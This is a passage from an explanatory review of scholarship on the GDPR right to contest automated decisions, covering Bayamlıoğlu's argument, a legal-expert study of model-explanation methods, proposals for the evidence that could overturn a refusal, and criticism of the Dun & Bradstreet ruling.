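Bayamlıoğlu cites French law as an example of prohibition. It bans fully or partly automated court decisions that evaluate someone's personality, but permits automated administrative decisions under strict conditions. For the other systems he would ban, he suggests that developers look for ways to combine software with human judgement.

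Black-box testing alone fits badly with the rest of Bayamlıoğlu's argument. He reserves it for cases where regulators cannot, or may not, impose constraints on the design of the model. The tests might then check only for minimum standards such as non-discrimination, "without involving a full-fledged contestation". But under his obligation of result, a controller must make its decisions contestable or stop automating them, and testing alone may let it continue automating decisions without making them contestable.

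Bayamlıoğlu suggests two safeguards that might narrow the gap, though he says only that there "may be need" for them. A regulator could suspend a decision as soon as somebody challenges it, or make the controller prove that the decision was justified. Suspension would help a customer whose account the bank has closed, but not an applicant refused a loan, because suspending the refusal would not grant the loan. Reversing the burden of proof is more promising. If the bank had to justify its refusal and could not explain its model, it should lose. That would restore the obligation of result, but the bank would have little reason to use a model it could defend only with black-box tests.

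The boundaries between the options are also unclear. Bayamlıoğlu writes that black-box testing may sometimes be enough under the second option too. If nobody can understand a model, a regulator could weigh its benefits against its risks and either ban it or permit it subject to tests. Article 22(3) contains no such balancing test, so an applicant has the right to contest a refusal however much money the software saves the bank.

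The invented bank, with its four features and fixed cut-off, would probably fall under the option that requires only first-layer duties, though it would still have to provide a human reviewer if the applicant asked for one. If it replaced its model with one that used a thousand features and changed every day, any of the other three options might apply. The article gives no procedure for choosing between them, and Bayamlıoğlu treats enforcement as outside its scope. He calls for research into which technical and legal barriers are genuine and which are pretexts for secrecy, and into when efficiency could justify a model harder to interpret. He returned to the subject in his doctoral thesis at Tilburg University, *Transparency for contesting automated decisions* (2023).

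## How later researchers have used and tested the argument

In the same year as Bayamlıoğlu, the American legal scholars Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued in *The Right to Contest AI* that the United States should let people contest automated decisions, including those of private companies. American proposals at the time relied mainly on audits and impact assessments of whole systems, and Kaminski and Urban wanted to add an individual right. They used the GDPR as one of their models, although they found its right to contest "barely articulated".

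Bayamlıoğlu focused on what people need to know in order to contest a decision. Kaminski and Urban add a way of comparing the procedures for contesting one. A legislature can set a general standard, such as a fair hearing, or a precise rule, such as requiring a bank to send written reasons and let the applicant reply before it decides again. It can regulate only the procedure, or also specify when the person complaining should win. These two choices give four types of procedure, which Kaminski and Urban illustrate with the GDPR, the EU's "right to be forgotten" and two American laws, one on copyright complaints about online material and one on disputed credit card charges.

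The GDPR sets a standard by requiring "suitable measures", but neither the regulation nor the Working Party's guidelines describes the steps for contesting a decision. A standard can suit very different organisations, but it leaves each to decide how much of a hearing it owes. Kaminski and Urban also warn that people may trust machine decisions too much and resist challenges to them. This is a problem for Bayamlıoğlu's obligation of result, because a refused applicant could have all the information she needs and still face a reviewer who assumes the software is right.

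### Researchers who cite the article

Some authors mention Bayamlıoğlu only in passing. *From Stem to Stern* (2024), a paper about contestability along AI supply chains, cites him for the statement that legal scholars "have proposed the right to contest", but he was interpreting a right that EU law already contained.

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, relied on Bayamlıoğlu much more. They took as premises his views that a controller cannot comply with Article 22 without making its decisions understandable to some extent, and that it must give people a way to challenge a decision and get an adequate response. They then asked GDPR experts whether existing software for explaining models is good enough to meet these requirements.

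The researchers invented a bank that uses a model to predict which customers are too risky for credit. They trained the model on German credit data, and it was right about 81.5% of the time. The experts played the bank's in-house legal adviser and judged explanations from four methods:

- global SHAP, a chart of how much each feature matters across all the model's decisions
- local SHAP, a chart of how much each feature contributed to one customer's result
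- DiCE, a table of imaginary customers, similar to the real one, whom the model would have accepted
- LORE, a pair of rules, one that accounts for the refusal and one that would have led to a different result.

State and colleagues contacted about thirty experts, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews of about half an hour each. Each participating expert saw global SHAP and two of the other methods, once for a customer the model had correctly classed as high-risk and once for one it had misclassified.

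The experts could not declare any of the four methods compliant with the GDPR. They generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and one wrote "I would need additional training" about interpreting global SHAP. DiCE did somewhat better. A small majority thought it would let a customer contest the refusal, but the experts considered it inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair. They were evenly divided on whether local SHAP would help anyone contest a decision. Their answers hardly changed when the model had misjudged the customer, which makes sense because an applicant needs the information to find out whether the bank has made a mistake.

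The experts were more likely to regard an explanation as compliant if it let people exercise their rights. This supports Bayamlıoğlu only weakly, because State and colleagues started from his premise and asked whether a customer could use each explanation to contest the decision. Some comments also fit his argument poorly. One participant thought customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". A lawyer said in an interview that the main concern would be an efficient procedure, whether or not anyone could understand the rules. The lawyer's comment supports his emphasis on procedure but not his view that people must understand a decision before they can challenge it.

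Only six people assessed DiCE and four assessed LORE, so one or two different answers could have removed a "small majority". State and colleagues selected participants for their expertise and did not ask any bank customers. They describe the results as a "limited illustration" of how legal experts reason. The presentation may have lowered the ratings, since several experts wanted plain text instead of charts, and one described the explanations as a good intermediate stage "before the final product".

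### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) adopt Bayamlıoğlu's description of the right to contest as the "backbone" of Article 22. They extend his account by defining when a challenge should succeed.

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a refusal by the bank's own cut-off, which sets how much risk of a mistake the bank accepts. They treat a refusal as incorrect if the true chance of repayment for someone with the applicant's actual characteristics is above that cut-off. The bank can wrongly refuse an applicant because it has only a model's estimate of that chance, and its data may contain errors.

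They argue that common explanation methods cannot show this. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that it refused her at an income of 30,000 euros and would have approved her at 30,100. She may feel that two such similar people deserve the same answer. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval at the higher income rather than her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues reach similar results for LIME, which estimates how each feature affects the outcome near a person's case, and Anchors, which looks for a set of facts sufficient to fix the outcome. Even if the applicant's intuition about lending is correct, a conflict between it and the explanation shows only that the model, like most models, makes a mistake somewhere near her case.

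This matters for *Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the Court of Justice suggested that a company might only have to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A rejected applicant could use this to spot a wrong entry in her file, but if her data are correct, it does not by itself show that the refusal was a mistake.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision: disagreement among equally good models, wrong input data and overlooked facts.

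Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from. Different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but reach different decisions about the same person. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would refuse her. Then 70% of the models are wrong if she should get the loan, and 30% are wrong if she should not. At least 30% are wrong in either case, so the estimated lower bound on the chance that the decision is wrong is min(0.30, 0.70) = 0.30. This assumes that her data are correct and that the bank's model is a random draw from the models that the same selection process could have produced.

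The figure is less useful to the applicant than it looks. It concerns the chance that a randomly drawn model will get her case wrong, before anyone knows its decision. Once the bank's model has refused her, the refusal may be correct and the 30 models in her favour mistaken. The bank could also point out that most of the models agree with it. The disagreement does show that her result depended partly on arbitrary choices, which seems a good reason for an employee to look at her file but a weaker reason to grant the loan.

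Wrong input data are a simpler case. If the applicant can prove that the bank used incorrect data, and the model would approve her with the correct data, the bank cannot defend the refusal without doubting its own model. To check this, she would need to see her data and try corrected values on the model. Correcting an error does not always change the outcome. In the invented refusal, the applicant was still just below the cut-off with the corrected payment record. But equally good models are especially likely to disagree about someone so close to the cut-off, and she could use that disagreement as further evidence.

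Overlooked facts are those the model never took into account. A student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay, and the loan applicant could show that she made six applications only to compare interest rates. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more facts cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the models are optimal. In practice the bank will rarely have a model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that the fact raises her chance of repayment enough to matter, and the two may negotiate.

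Bayamlıoğlu sets out what people need to know about an automated decision but not what evidence should make a controller reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues do, but they let people dispute less, because they leave the decision-maker's own norms unchallenged. If an applicant's true chance of repayment is 89% and the cut-off is 90%, refusing her is correct by their definition, even if such loans make money on average. Bayamlıoğlu would let her dispute the cut-off itself. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can object to a cut-off or to discrimination, but set those objections aside. They acknowledge that their approach works best when both sides want an accurate decision, which a bank may not want if it has to pay for the review.

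Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three kinds of evidence. Their case is strongest for overlooked facts, because Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view. For disagreement among models, they rely on a broad interpretation of "explanation" and on a passage in Recital 71 about minimising errors. A bank might reasonably object that it has only one model and would have to train the others to comply. They acknowledge this burden, but question whether a controller should automate a decision at all if it cannot give people enough support to contest it. Bayamlıoğlu's obligation of result leads to much the same conclusion.

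### Related arguments and criticism of the Court

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar view of explanations without discussing Bayamlıoğlu. They cite Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) and Maja Brkan (2019) for the idea that a right to explanation derives from the right to contest. Bayamlıoğlu also draws on Mendoza and Bygrave, so this part of his argument was not entirely new.

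Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. They call a decision contestable if the person has enough information to trigger a review. The results of Freiesleben and colleagues are therefore less damaging to Bayamlıoğlu's argument than they first appear, because an explanation that cannot prove a refusal wrong may still be enough to trigger a review.

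Even so, a single counterfactual explanation, which describes one change that would have altered the result, often gives people little help in contesting a decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whose applications for low-skill service jobs failed because of personality tests. To build a discrimination claim, he needed to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. An employer might have told him instead that he needed more work experience, which could have been equally true but of no use to his claim. A company that expects a complaint has a reason to choose the explanation that doesn't support one. Some discrimination also depends on a combination of traits. A model might reject a non-white woman who would have got an interview if she had been a white man, but who would still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex had been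 different.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the system. They would limit the number of questions, because someone with unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer private data from it. Bayamlıoğlu had already suggested software tests and a public body that could challenge decisions on people's behalf. The case worker is a more modest idea, since applicants would still make the challenge themselves.

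The company's power to choose the explanation is also central to Ljubiša Metikoš's criticism of the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet*. In a March 2025 blog post, Metikoš, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, called the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for contestation (Metikoš, 2025). He objected that the Court had excluded in-depth technical information and introduced a burdensome balancing procedure.

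In an August 2025 column, *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš warned that explanations could placate people without helping them contest anything. Research on procedural justice shows that people can value being heard even when it has no effect on the outcome. A company could exploit this by giving a refused customer a considerate explanation that contains nothing she could use to challenge the refusal. Explanations of complex models can also contradict each other, and an outsider without technical information cannot tell which to believe. If the company claims a trade secret, the claim goes to an overburdened authority or court, and the company gains time.

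Metikoš concludes that the GDPR provides "not a right to an accurate explanation". This overstates the law, because the Court requires companies to describe the procedure and principles they actually applied. The practical objection is stronger, since a customer given only a simplified account has little chance of finding out whether it is true. The column does not cite Bayamlıoğlu, but his second-layer transparency addresses the same difficulty by letting examiners inspect what the customer cannot. Metikoš would go further and require models simple enough to explain reliably wherever the stakes are high, whereas Bayamlıoğlu treats simpler models as one option among several. Metikoš suggests that the Court could still interpret Article 86 of the AI Act as requiring such models.

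Other legal scholars have tried to make the ruling more usable. *Going beyond computer says no* (2026), in the *Tilburg Law Review*, takes the view that the Court left open what counts as meaningful information, and proposes guidelines based on ideas from computer science and American standards agencies. Mike (2026), of Corvinus University in Budapest, concludes that software for explaining models is legally necessary for disclosures to help people contest decisions under Article 22(3). He considers it insufficient without genuine human oversight, rights to challenge and risk assessments. This combination resembles Bayamlıoğlu's two layers.
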